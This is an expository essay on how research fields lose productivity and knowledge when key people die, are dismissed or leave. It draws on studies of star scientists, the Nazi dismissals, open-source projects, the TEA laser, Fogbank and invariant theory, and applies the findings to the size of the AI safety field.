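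This conclusion assumes that co-authors of the scientists who died and those of the matched scientists would have followed the same path if nobody had died. Researchers can't observe that directly, but Oettl found no clear difference between the two groups in the seven years before the deaths. Obituaries often don't give the cause of death, so some of the scientists may have died after a long illness. If their collaborators had time to prepare, the figures probably understate the effect of a sudden loss.

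### What collaborators lose

The best-known study of this kind, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), considers only sudden deaths. It starts with 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The study excludes anyone whose death colleagues could have foreseen, which leaves 112. On average, these scientists died at 57 and had written papers with 47 other researchers at American medical schools.

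After a star died, collaborators' output, again weighted by journal, fell by 8.2% compared with the matched group. Their output excluding papers written with the star fell by 5.3%, so their work with other people suffered too. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of reversing. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues assigned made-up death dates to the collaborators of living stars and found no effect.

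A loss of 5% or 8% is modest for one person, but a 5.3% loss across 47 people equals the work of about two and a half average collaborators, in addition to the star's own work.

Unfinished joint projects don't explain much of the decline, since the average collaborator had last published with the star nine years earlier. The closest collaborators, those with at least ten joint papers, also didn't lose significantly more than the rest. They seem to have made up part of the loss by publishing more with other people, although that estimate is imprecise.

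The loss of the star's ideas fits the evidence better. The quarter of collaborators with the most overlap with the star's research topics lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for everyone else. (These percentages follow from the paper's results table. Its text gives 12.2% for the overlapping group, which appears to be only the loss beyond that of other collaborators.) Collaborators at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere. People who had only appeared alongside the star in the middle of a list of authors had no measurable loss.

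A more cynical explanation is that stars help their friends to get grants. Azoulay and colleagues found no extra loss among collaborators of stars who had recently sat on review panels at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. That is weak evidence, because only about five of the 112 stars had done so. They also found no effect from the star's contacts on those panels or position in the co-author network. But they couldn't test every kind of favour, such as influence over journal editors, and they call their own case for lost ideas circumstantial.

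Experience seems to protect collaborators from this effect, which shrank with career age and was no longer measurable for those who had received their highest degree more than 25 years earlier. Senior scientists presumably have more ideas and contacts of their own.

### Helpful stars and ordinary teammates

Not all productive scientists leave such a gap. Oettl measured helpfulness by counting how often other immunologists thanked a scientist in the acknowledgments of 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. Scientists counted as helpful if they had been in the top 20% for acknowledgments in any year, and as productive if they had reached the top 5% for both citations and journal-weighted papers. These two criteria divided the 149 scientists who died into four groups.

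| Group | Scientists who died | Change in co-authors' output |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and productive | 35 | −20% |
| Helpful only | 28 | −10% |
| Productive only | 17 | +12% |
| Neither | 69 | No clear change |

As a group, the productive stars resemble the life scientists in *Superstar Extinction*. Their co-authors lost about 12%, somewhat more than the 8.2% that Azoulay and colleagues found. The table shows that the effect varied widely within this group. Co-authors of productive scientists who were not especially helpful appear to have done better without them, perhaps because the co-authors had more time for other work.

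That surprising gain deserves some doubt because it comes from only 17 deaths. Also, when Oettl compared all four groups directly, the co-authors of these scientists did not differ significantly from those of scientists who were neither helpful nor productive. Oettl calculated margins of error as if each pair of co-authors were independent, although a star's co-authors, 64 on average, all experienced the same death. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping the pairs by star.

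Losing a helpful scientist affected the quality of co-authors' papers more than the number. These co-authors published about as many papers as those who lost someone neither helpful nor productive, but in less-cited journals. Their later papers received 22% fewer citations if the helpful scientist had also been productive, and 27% fewer if not.

The type of help mattered too. Oettl found an extra loss of about 15% when the dead scientist had been a leading source of advice and criticism, and about 10% when the scientist had supplied materials such as cells or antibodies. Losing someone who gave technical assistance had no clear effect. The gap between advice and materials makes sense, since a laboratory can replace a supplier of antibodies more easily than a person who spots flaws in arguments. But some acknowledgments are compliments to powerful people, so the measure captures status as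 well as help.

Losing a scientist who isn't a star can also set back the people who worked with them. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study inventors who lost a co-inventor to an early death. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned 4% less than similar inventors and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, where people had built up experience of working together.

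In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, closeness made no significant difference. This may be because the relationships were different. Most of the life scientists ran their own laboratories and hadn't published with the star for years, so they mainly lost a source of ideas. Inventors who work together every day lose a working partnership, which even a replacement with the same skills has to rebuild. A small research team working on one project is more like the inventors.

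### What outsiders do after a star's death

Studies of collaborators can't show whether a field shrinks, because other people may take over. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, 41% of whom died suddenly.

The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they change their minds. To test this, the researchers needed a definition of a subfield that did not depend on who worked with whom. They took every paper from the five years before a star's death on which the star was last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. They used an algorithm from the medical database PubMed to find all the papers on similar topics. This produced 3,076 subfields, averaging 76 papers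 each, which they compared with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive.

Papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the total, the 8.6% rise represents more papers than the 20.7% fall. Out of every 100 papers, the number by collaborators falls from 11 to about 9 and the number by everyone else rises from 89 to about 97, a net gain of roughly 5%. This is in line with the study's overall estimate of 5.2%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change.

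This calculation leaves out the star's own papers, before and after the death. A subfield could therefore gain 5% by this measure and still produce less than it would have if the star had lived.

Outsiders' output grew most among highly cited papers. They published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% of their year for citations, 26% more in the next 4%, and 13% more in the rest of the top quarter, with no clear increase in less-cited work. Citations measure attention more directly than truth or usefulness, but they suggest that other scientists found the new work valuable.

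Most of the new papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. These papers addressed the subfield's mainstream questions but cited more recent research and more work from other fields. They didn't generally overturn the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether later papers still cited the older work alongside the new, and found no sign of a radical break.

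The outsiders' gains held up when the researchers used different statistical methods or combined all of a star's subfields into one. The collaborators' decline was smaller in some of these checks, so its direction is more reliable than the exact figure of 20.7%. The outsiders' gains came mostly in the subfields of stars who died relatively young. They were small and uncertain in the subfields of older stars, which doesn't fit the popular picture of young scientists waiting for an old guard to die.

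The newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved from other subjects, so those subjects must have lost some of their work, and nobody knows how valuable it would have been. The study therefore shows that losing a leading scientist can renew a subfield, but not that science as a whole benefits.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

Stars blocking their rivals' grants and papers can't explain a pattern across thousands of subfields. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH review panels, and only three others edited journals.

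Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Outsiders' papers rose 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, but only about 4% after the death of other stars, a rise too small to distinguish from zero. The rise was also larger in subfields where the star had written a greater share of the papers. A newcomer may reasonably expect to lose an argument with the best-known expert, or assume that the expert has already answered the interesting questions.

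The star's death did not always open the subfield. The following estimates cover only the more highly cited stars.

| Situation when the star died | Rise in outsiders' papers: low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of topics in the subfield | 22% | 7% |
| How often its authors worked in closed groups | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators, a sign of influence at journals | 16% | 9% |
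| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

Outsiders published less after the star's death if the subfield was close-knit or if the star's collaborators controlled more of its resources. Where collaborators had sat on NIH review panels, outsiders' output did not rise at all. The pattern is consistent, but many of the individual differences are not statistically significant. Chance determined when the star died but not whether the subfield was close-knit, so something else about close-knit subfields, such as the difficulty of their methods, might have kept outsiders out.

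The findings for collaborators and outsiders are compatible. Collaborators lose a source of ideas and advice that many never fully replace. The loss also gives outsiders less reason to stay away, and over about five years their extra papers make up for the ones the collaborators no longer write. Which effect is larger depends on how many capable people work in nearby fields and how easily they can enter.

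### The scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

Unlike a death, which removes one person, a law the Nazi government passed in April 1933 removed many leading scientists from universities within months by expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used these dismissals to study the people who remained. The dismissals are informative because a department's losses depended on whom it happened to employ, and some departments lost nobody.

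*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reports that 18.3% of German mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. They were younger than the professors who stayed and had produced nearly half of the profession's research, measured by citations. Göttingen, one of the two leading centres, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians. When the Nazi education minister asked how mathematics was doing there, David Hilbert, its most famous professor, replied, "There is really none any more."

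The number of professors a department lost was a poor measure of the damage. The technical university at Aachen lost three of its seven mathematics professors, but the department's average citations per professor rose because those who left had fewer citations than those who stayed. Waldinger therefore used this average to measure quality, and compared the careers of 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938.

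| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is roughly half the average, so losing good teachers did lasting harm. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated soon afterwards and could hardly supervise their former students from abroad. The Nazi government's other changes to universities applied across the country, so they can't easily explain why students did worse in the departments that had lost their best professors.

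Established scientists depended much less on the people around them. In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs and found no evidence that losing colleagues in their department made them less productive, even when those colleagues were outstanding. An earlier version with the same title found a strong effect from the quality of a professor's co-authors. That finding deserves less weight because the published abstract reports only the result for local colleagues, but it agrees with the studies of the deaths of star scientists. Both suggest that working together matters more than working in the same building.

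A department can lose a great deal even when its remaining professors work as well as before. It loses the dismissed scientists' own research and may struggle to find anyone as good to replace them. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. A 10% loss of human capital (the scientists and their abilities) lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings and other physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, but it later recovered.

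People were thus four times as important as buildings in the short run, and harder to replace. The comparison is less clear for research that needs very expensive equipment, such as work on large AI models.

### Software projects without their main developers

Research papers show how much people publish after a loss, but not whether anyone continues a particular project. Open-source software shows this more directly, because the public record includes who wrote each part of a program and when they stopped contributing.

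*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* found that 65% of the 133 popular GitHub projects it examined had a bus factor of one or two, meaning they depended on very few people. The method infers who knows the code from who wrote the files, so it can miss someone who understands it without having changed it. The researchers also asked developers about the results. In 84% of valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the people identified were the main authors, but in only 53% did they at least partly agree with the estimated bus factor.

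Several of the same researchers then studied what happened after key developers left. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 315 (16%) had lost all the developers they depended on. New core developers took over 128 of those 315 projects (41%).

That is probably close to a best case, since the code was public and the projects were popular. Even so, the new developers reported trouble finding the time and getting permission to change the original code. Taking over a research project with private code may require both access to the code and an employer's approval.

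### What carries over to AI safety

The life sciences are much larger than AI safety. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while McAleese estimated that about 600 people did technical AI safety research in 2025. In a field of 600, losing one person and 5% to 8% of the work of 47 collaborators would reduce total output by about 1%. A single topic could lose a larger share. AI control had 11 researchers in McAleese's table. If one of them stopped working and the other ten each produced 17% less, as the collaborators whose work was closest to a star's did, the topic would lose the work of 2.7 people, or about a quarter of its output.

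Newcomers could replace some of that work. Thousands of machine-learning researchers have relevant skills, and some might welcome a topic without a dominant expert. But AI safety partly lacks the conditions that helped outsiders in the life sciences. The field is close-knit, most of its philanthropic money comes from one funder, and trusted references matter in hiring. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that insiders are more likely to take over where research requires expensive, specialised equipment. Unreleased AI models are an example, because companies decide who can use them.

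A new topic may also have too little published work to attract anyone. The subfields that outsiders entered already had dozens of papers, established methods and a public agency funding research, so a newcomer could read the star's work, see an opportunity and apply for a grant. If a leading AI safety researcher is lost before publishing a topic's central idea, there may be nothing for an outsider to improve. Azoulay and colleagues note that control by a leading scientist may even help a field at the start by giving it shared assumptions and methods for others to build on.

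Newcomers' work could also arrive too late to help with the AI systems that the lost researcher was studying. Five years is a short time in the history of biology, but most of AI safety's current organisations were less than five years old in 2025.

The results for students probably transfer better, because AI safety has many junior researchers and few experienced supervisors. German doctoral students suffered when their professors left, while established scientists in the same departments showed no measurable effect. A fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks is much shorter than a doctorate, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. Still, a mentor's departure seems likely to harm fellows more than senior colleagues who already have their own projects and contacts.

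Most researchers an AI safety organisation loses, however, have only changed jobs, and many can still publish and teach. Similarly, the dismissed German mathematicians who found posts abroad could resume their research, so the world lost less mathematics than Germany did.

*Why Stars Matter*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, found that hiring a star did not make a university department's existing members more productive overall. Those in related areas became more productive, but those in unrelated areas became less so. The main benefit was that the department then recruited better people. An organisation that loses a well-known researcher may therefore first notice the damage in weaker job applicants, even if the remaining staff work as well as before.

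A leading researcher's move to a secretive company could harm a topic more than the evidence from star scientists' deaths suggests. Former collaborators lose the researcher's advice and new ideas, much as they would after a death. But outsiders know that the researcher is still working on the problem, with more money and better models, and may decide that they can't compete. The topic would then lose some of the collaborators' work without gaining the contributions that newcomers made after the deaths.

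## How does a field forget what it once knew?

Newcomers could take over a dead scientist's topic partly because they could read the papers, but papers aren't always enough. A laboratory can have every article about a device and still fail to build it, and a library can hold a complete proof that hardly anyone can follow.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest type could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried.

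Every laboratory that succeeded in building the laser had learned from another that already had one working, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Collins added in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded with help only from a middleman who had never built the laser himself.

Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves that its authors have done something, but never contains enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists who received visitors were subtler. They answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what mattered wouldn't know what to ask.

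Often the builders didn't know what mattered either. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the more advanced version of the laser worked. Another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. The shape of the electrodes mattered less than people thought. The laboratory that supplied the design gave equations for the shape and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make, but another British group had filed theirs roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked well. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

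The laboratories rarely talked to each other. Most of the help available within Britain came from one government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead that it had little to fear from sharing, while the other six saw each other as competitors. Of the 15 possible pairs among those six, eight had not heard of each other's work on the laser, and they arranged no new contacts after Collins told them. Grimbledon was therefore the kind of hub that network studies warn about, although a map of co-authorship would not have shown it.

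Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in developing the advanced version, so a capable group could reinvent much of it. A later article also gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements.

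Missing tacit knowledge can cause much longer delays. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how long a crystal keeps vibrating. Western scientists didn't manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on the knowledge of how to make them.

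### Fogbank

The British laser builders could phone someone for help, but the American government had a harder time with Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the case.

The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the production plant in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it had few records of the manufacturing process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

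The NNSA knew all this and sensibly planned to open a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, to practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider developing a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money after 2003 and resumed only partly. The NNSA also shelved the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because the NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. The NNSA had itself warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that this assumption is often wrong.

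In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The delay and extra work cost $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems and recovering the lost process, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on standby.

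The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning contributed at least as much to the trouble as the loss of trained staff. GAO's account supports this, since the programme's delay almost exactly matched the delay in opening the plant. But the two explanations are compatible, because the NNSA needed two years for relearning once the knowledge was gone, and it lost one of those years to bad management.

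*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory article summarised in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, gives a more surprising explanation. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not realised that the finished material needed an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The modern process removed the impurity when it cleaned that ingredient.

Better records would therefore have helped less than one might expect. The original staff could not have written down a fact they didn't know, or revealed it in interviews after they retired. Nobody fully understood why the old plant worked, and it kept working only as long as nobody changed anything. A stored sample of the original ingredient might have been more useful than a detailed manual.

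The recovery did succeed. In a 2009 statement that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced, the NNSA said that it had resolved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. But the NNSA had a pilot plant, several national laboratories and a customer who could not do without the product, advantages that few research groups have.

### Could a whole technology be uninvented?

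MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that something similar could happen to nuclear weapons as a whole. If design work stopped and no new generation learned it, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but limited sense. The physics would still be in the textbooks, but building a bomb would again require some invention.

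The original Los Alamos physicists badly underestimated the work of building an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory, drawn up in 1942, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical problems that had looked trivial on paper, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

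The Soviet Union then took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the original project, despite having a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the original bomb. A few experienced people evidently do not bring a whole organisation's skills with them.

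American weapons designers gave similar evidence about their own work in the late 1980s. Their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, but they called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25% of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. By one estimate the country had about 50 good designers, down from a peak of 80. If each worked for 30 years, keeping 50 would take fewer than two recruits a year, so a field of that size could easily stop training enough people without anyone noticing.

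There are good reasons to doubt the theory. Some of these designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing at the time, so it suited them to say that their skill could not be written down. They also worked on compact modern weapons, which leave little room for error compared with cruder designs. MacKenzie acknowledges that the first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against any strong version of the theory. The more modest conclusion is that losing the designers would set a country back years and make its weapons worse, but would not stop a determined government.

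### How invariant theory died, and what was left

AI safety includes both practical and theoretical work. Fogbank and bombs involve factories, so the history of mathematics is the closer comparison for the theoretical side, which one might expect to be less vulnerable to forgetting.

Invariant theory studies what stays the same when one changes the coordinates of a polynomial. In a familiar example, the quadratic ax² + bx + c, replacing x by x − 5 changes b and c but not b² − 4ac. In the second half of the nineteenth century, mathematicians in several countries worked out enormous lists of these unchanging quantities for more complicated polynomials. Around 1890 David Hilbert solved the subject's central problem with a new and much more abstract method, and by the early twentieth century people were calling the subject dead.

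The usual explanation for the death of invariant theory is that Hilbert solved its main problems. Fisher, in *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966) and its sequel, *The Last Invariant Theorists* (1967), looked instead at the people in the field. He noted that a field can survive much worse news than a solution. When Kurt Gödel proved that Hilbert's goal for the foundations of mathematics was unattainable, Hilbert and others carried on with mathematical logic because they still had other questions to answer.

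According to Fisher, a field needs a next generation to ask those questions. Groups of mathematicians disagree about whether a subject is too hard or too dull, and in practice the dispute ends when one of the groups disappears. A university chair does little to protect a subject, because the next professor of mathematics often works on something completely different. Emmy Noether wrote her doctorate on invariants and then became one of the founders of modern algebra. Her move was a great gain for mathematics, but it left invariant theory with one fewer person to teach it.

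A hostile reviewer of *The death of a mathematical theory* objected that Fisher had relied on second-hand material and never compared invariant theory with other old subjects. The reviewer thought that other disciplines had absorbed the essential parts of invariant theory, and that its name had disappeared more completely than the knowledge. That criticism seems right as far as it goes. In *What is invariant theory, really?*, Rota (2001) counts algebraic geometry and several other flourishing fields as having grown out of invariant theory. Fisher explains why nobody called themselves an invariant theorist any more, which is a different question from what happened to the results.

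But the reviewer also named one thing that mathematicians really had forgotten, the "symbolic method". Nineteenth-century experts would treat a complicated polynomial as if it were a power of a simple one, do the easy algebra, and translate the answer back. They used the method brilliantly but never fully explained why it was valid. The reviewer thought it would have died anyway, but imagined a genius might one day find new uses for it.

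A revival came less than 20 years after Fisher's paper, when Kung and Rota (1984) gave the symbolic method a rigorous foundation in *The Invariant Theory of Binary Forms*. They kept the old notation wherever they could but had to write most of the proofs anew. They found serious gaps even in the supposedly finished parts of the subject. Several generations later, a reader could no longer easily tell which statements the old authors had firmly established and which were only likely conjectures. The old authors and their students would have known, but they saw no need to write it down because their readers knew it too.

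Some results had disappeared from view. Certain basic invariants stop being basic when one allows polynomials of higher degree, because one can then build them from simpler ones. A few remain basic forever, and the nineteenth-century mathematician J. J. Sylvester called them perpetuants. In 1890 the mathematician Stroh proved a formula for how many there are. Kraft and Procesi write in *Perpetuants* (2018) that the word had hardly appeared in a mathematical paper in the previous 70 years, and that Wikipedia's article on the subject cited the wrong paper by Stroh.

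Kraft and Procesi reconstructed Stroh's proof, which they thought remarkably modern, and then solved a problem Sylvester had posed by giving an explicit list of the perpetuants. All the papers they needed had been available for more than a century. They knew to look because Gian-Carlo Rota, who co-authored the 1984 revival, had once mentioned perpetuants to them "with an enigmatic smile".

### Two proofs that few people understood

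Other important proofs have nearly met the same fate while mathematicians were still using them. In 1981 Michael Freedman proved the disc embedding theorem, a result about four-dimensional spaces. Topologists often need to remove unwanted crossings between surfaces, and can do so if they find a disc that doesn't cross itself. Freedman showed when such a disc exists, using a construction with infinitely many stages. The theorem settled a four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, which asks how to recognise a sphere, and Freedman won a Fields Medal in 1986.

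Freedman's published proof was extremely hard to read, and only a handful of people understood all of it. Everyone else trusted them and cited the theorem. In 2013 Freedman explained the proof in a series of video lectures to mathematicians in Bonn. Younger topologists turned the lectures into a book of nearly 500 pages, *The Disc Embedding Theorem*, which came out in 2021. They could do this because Freedman was still alive, remembered the proof and was willing to answer questions about work he had done more than 30 years earlier.

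The classification of finite simple groups is a much bigger problem. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers, and the theorem lists every one. The proof took about 100 mathematicians several decades and fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one part depended on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for about 20 years while mainly specialists knew about the gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004, in a work of more than 1,200 pages.

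Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon also began writing a second, better organised proof. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. His colleagues continued, later with Inna Capdeboscq, and had reached the tenth volume by 2023. Most of the people who built the original proof are now retired or dead, and few younger mathematicians have taken their place, because spending ten years on a theorem that mathematicians already accept is a poor way to start a career.

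Computers can now do part of this work. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a machine-checked version of the odd order theorem, one of the early steps towards the classification. The original proof filled about 255 pages, and checking it took the team six years. AI systems can now write such formal proofs too, so checking the whole classification, or Freedman's theorem, in the same way is far more realistic.

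A machine-checked proof removes the need to trust a few ageing experts about whether the theorem is true. Machine checking would also have exposed the gap in the classification at once, because a proof checker rejects an incomplete proof. But it doesn't by itself teach anyone why the strategy works or how to adapt it to a new problem. An AI system that could explain the proof to a student would help with that. Neither would have kept perpetuants from being forgotten, because someone still has to be interested enough to ask about them.

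### The arithmetic of forgetting

None of these stories gives a rate. Economists have estimated one for factories, where they can measure how many hours of labour each product takes. The usual model is

Kₜ₊₁ = λKₜ + qₜ

Here Kₜ is the stock of know-how in month t, λ (lambda) is the share of it that remains a month later, and qₜ is the experience gained that month. If λ is 1, nobody forgets anything and know-how is the total of all past experience. If work stops, qₜ is zero and the stock is multiplied by λ every month, so λ¹² of it is left after a year.

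| | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how left after a year without work | 3% | 54% |
| Time until half is gone | 2.4 months | 13.5 months |
| Left after a year at a quarter of the usual work | 27% | 66% |

The last row assumes that the factory had worked at a constant rate for a long time. The stock then settles at q/(1 − λ), where new experience replaces what people forget. Cutting the work to a quarter eventually cuts the stock to a quarter, whatever the value of λ, but when λ is 0.95 the decline is slow enough for a factory to recover from a bad year.

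The two values in the table correspond roughly to two estimates for the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated that the yards kept only about 75% of their know-how from one month to the next. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) found a much lower loss of roughly 4% to 6% a month.

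Evidence from aircraft production is closer to Thompson's figure. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard examined Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, which needed more labour per plane after production slowed in the 1970s. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 39% of its know-how each year, a λ of about 0.96. The original shipyard estimate probably overstates the rate of forgetting, but even at the lower estimates, a factory loses about half its know-how in a year or two without work.

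On a typical learning curve, each doubling of experience reduces the labour needed by 20%, so losing half the know-how raises it by 25%. A yard that kept 54% of its know-how after a year's pause, the higher of the two estimates, would need about 22% more hours per ship than before, while one that kept 3%, the lower estimate, would need about three times as many hours as before.

None of these numbers apply directly to research, because shipbuilders repeat the same task, which researchers usually try to avoid. Papers and code also preserve part of what a research group knows without extra effort. The model is most relevant to the practical side of research, such as running large experiments, where skill comes from repetition and becomes outdated when the tools change.

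### Do small groups lose skills?

The factory model treats an organisation's know-how as a single stock. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked how the number of people affects whether a skill survives. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he imagined a population of N people in which each new generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original. A few are better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of these becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill changes in each generation by

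−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The number α measures how much a typical copy falls short, so it is larger for harder skills. The number β measures how much the copies vary. A larger population has a better chance of producing an exceptional copy, which is why N helps. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill needs about 83 people if α is five times β, and about 616 if α is seven times β. A moderately harder skill can thus require a population more than seven times as large, and a shrinking group will lose its most difficult skills first.

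Henrich used the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools but stopped several thousand years ago. In Henrich's view, the population had become too small and isolated to maintain its more complex skills.

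Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. Volunteers in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 played a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Everyone first saw how to make both, and could later learn from others in their group. In larger groups, designs deteriorated less, players found more improvements, and the group was more likely to keep both skills in use. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but a short game among strangers is very different from life in Tasmania over thousands of years.

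Archaeologists and other anthropologists have strongly disputed the historical part of the theory. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment, and that hunter-gatherers tend to have complex tools where finding food is risky. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological evidence for the theory is poor and that models like Henrich's make unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. In many traditional societies, children learn mostly from their parents rather than from the best toolmaker in the population.

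That objection changes the mathematics. If everyone copies their own parent, the term ln N disappears and the average skill changes by −α + 0.577β, so a hard skill declines just as fast among a million people as among a hundred. A large population protects a skill only if learners can recognise the best practitioner and get access to them.

Research is somewhere between the two versions, because a student can read the best paper in the world but learns most of the craft from one supervisor. Nobody has measured α or β for a research skill, so the formula can't show whether the 11 people McAleese counted in AI control are too few. The formula does suggest that adding people to a small topic will do little to preserve its skills if the newcomers can't learn from those who have them.

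### Four causes of forgetting

The cases differ in what went missing, and so in what it took to recover.

| Case | Main cause | What was still available | What recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | No record of the details that mattered | People with working lasers | Visits, calls and exchanges of staff |
| Fogbank | No practice for years, and few records | A pilot plant | At least a year's delay and $69 million |
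| Airliner production | Less practice | The factory and its plans | More labour per plane |
| Symbolic method | No successors | The old papers | New foundations and mostly new proofs |
| Disc theorem | No record that most experts could follow | The author | Lectures and a long book |
| Finite simple groups | Too few successors | Some of the original experts | Decades of rewriting, still under way in 2023 |
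| Perpetuants | No reason to look | A proof from 1890 | One person who remembered the word |

Lost knowledge was easiest to recover when somebody who had it was still alive and willing to talk. The British laser builders could save months with a phone call, and Freedman's lectures gave younger topologists a way into a proof that had defeated most readers for 30 years. Once the last such person has gone, recovery becomes much harder, and a field may make the effort only if it urgently needs the result. The American government did so because it needed its warheads, but perpetuants went unrecovered for more than a century because nobody needed them.

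Knowledge is easiest to lose unnoticed when nobody has a reason to look for it. Everyone in the room can see when a laser fails, but a researcher who has never heard of an old result works without it or proves it again. AI safety risks losing knowledge this way when groups abandon an approach without publishing why. The table must understate the problem, because it can only include losses that somebody eventually noticed.

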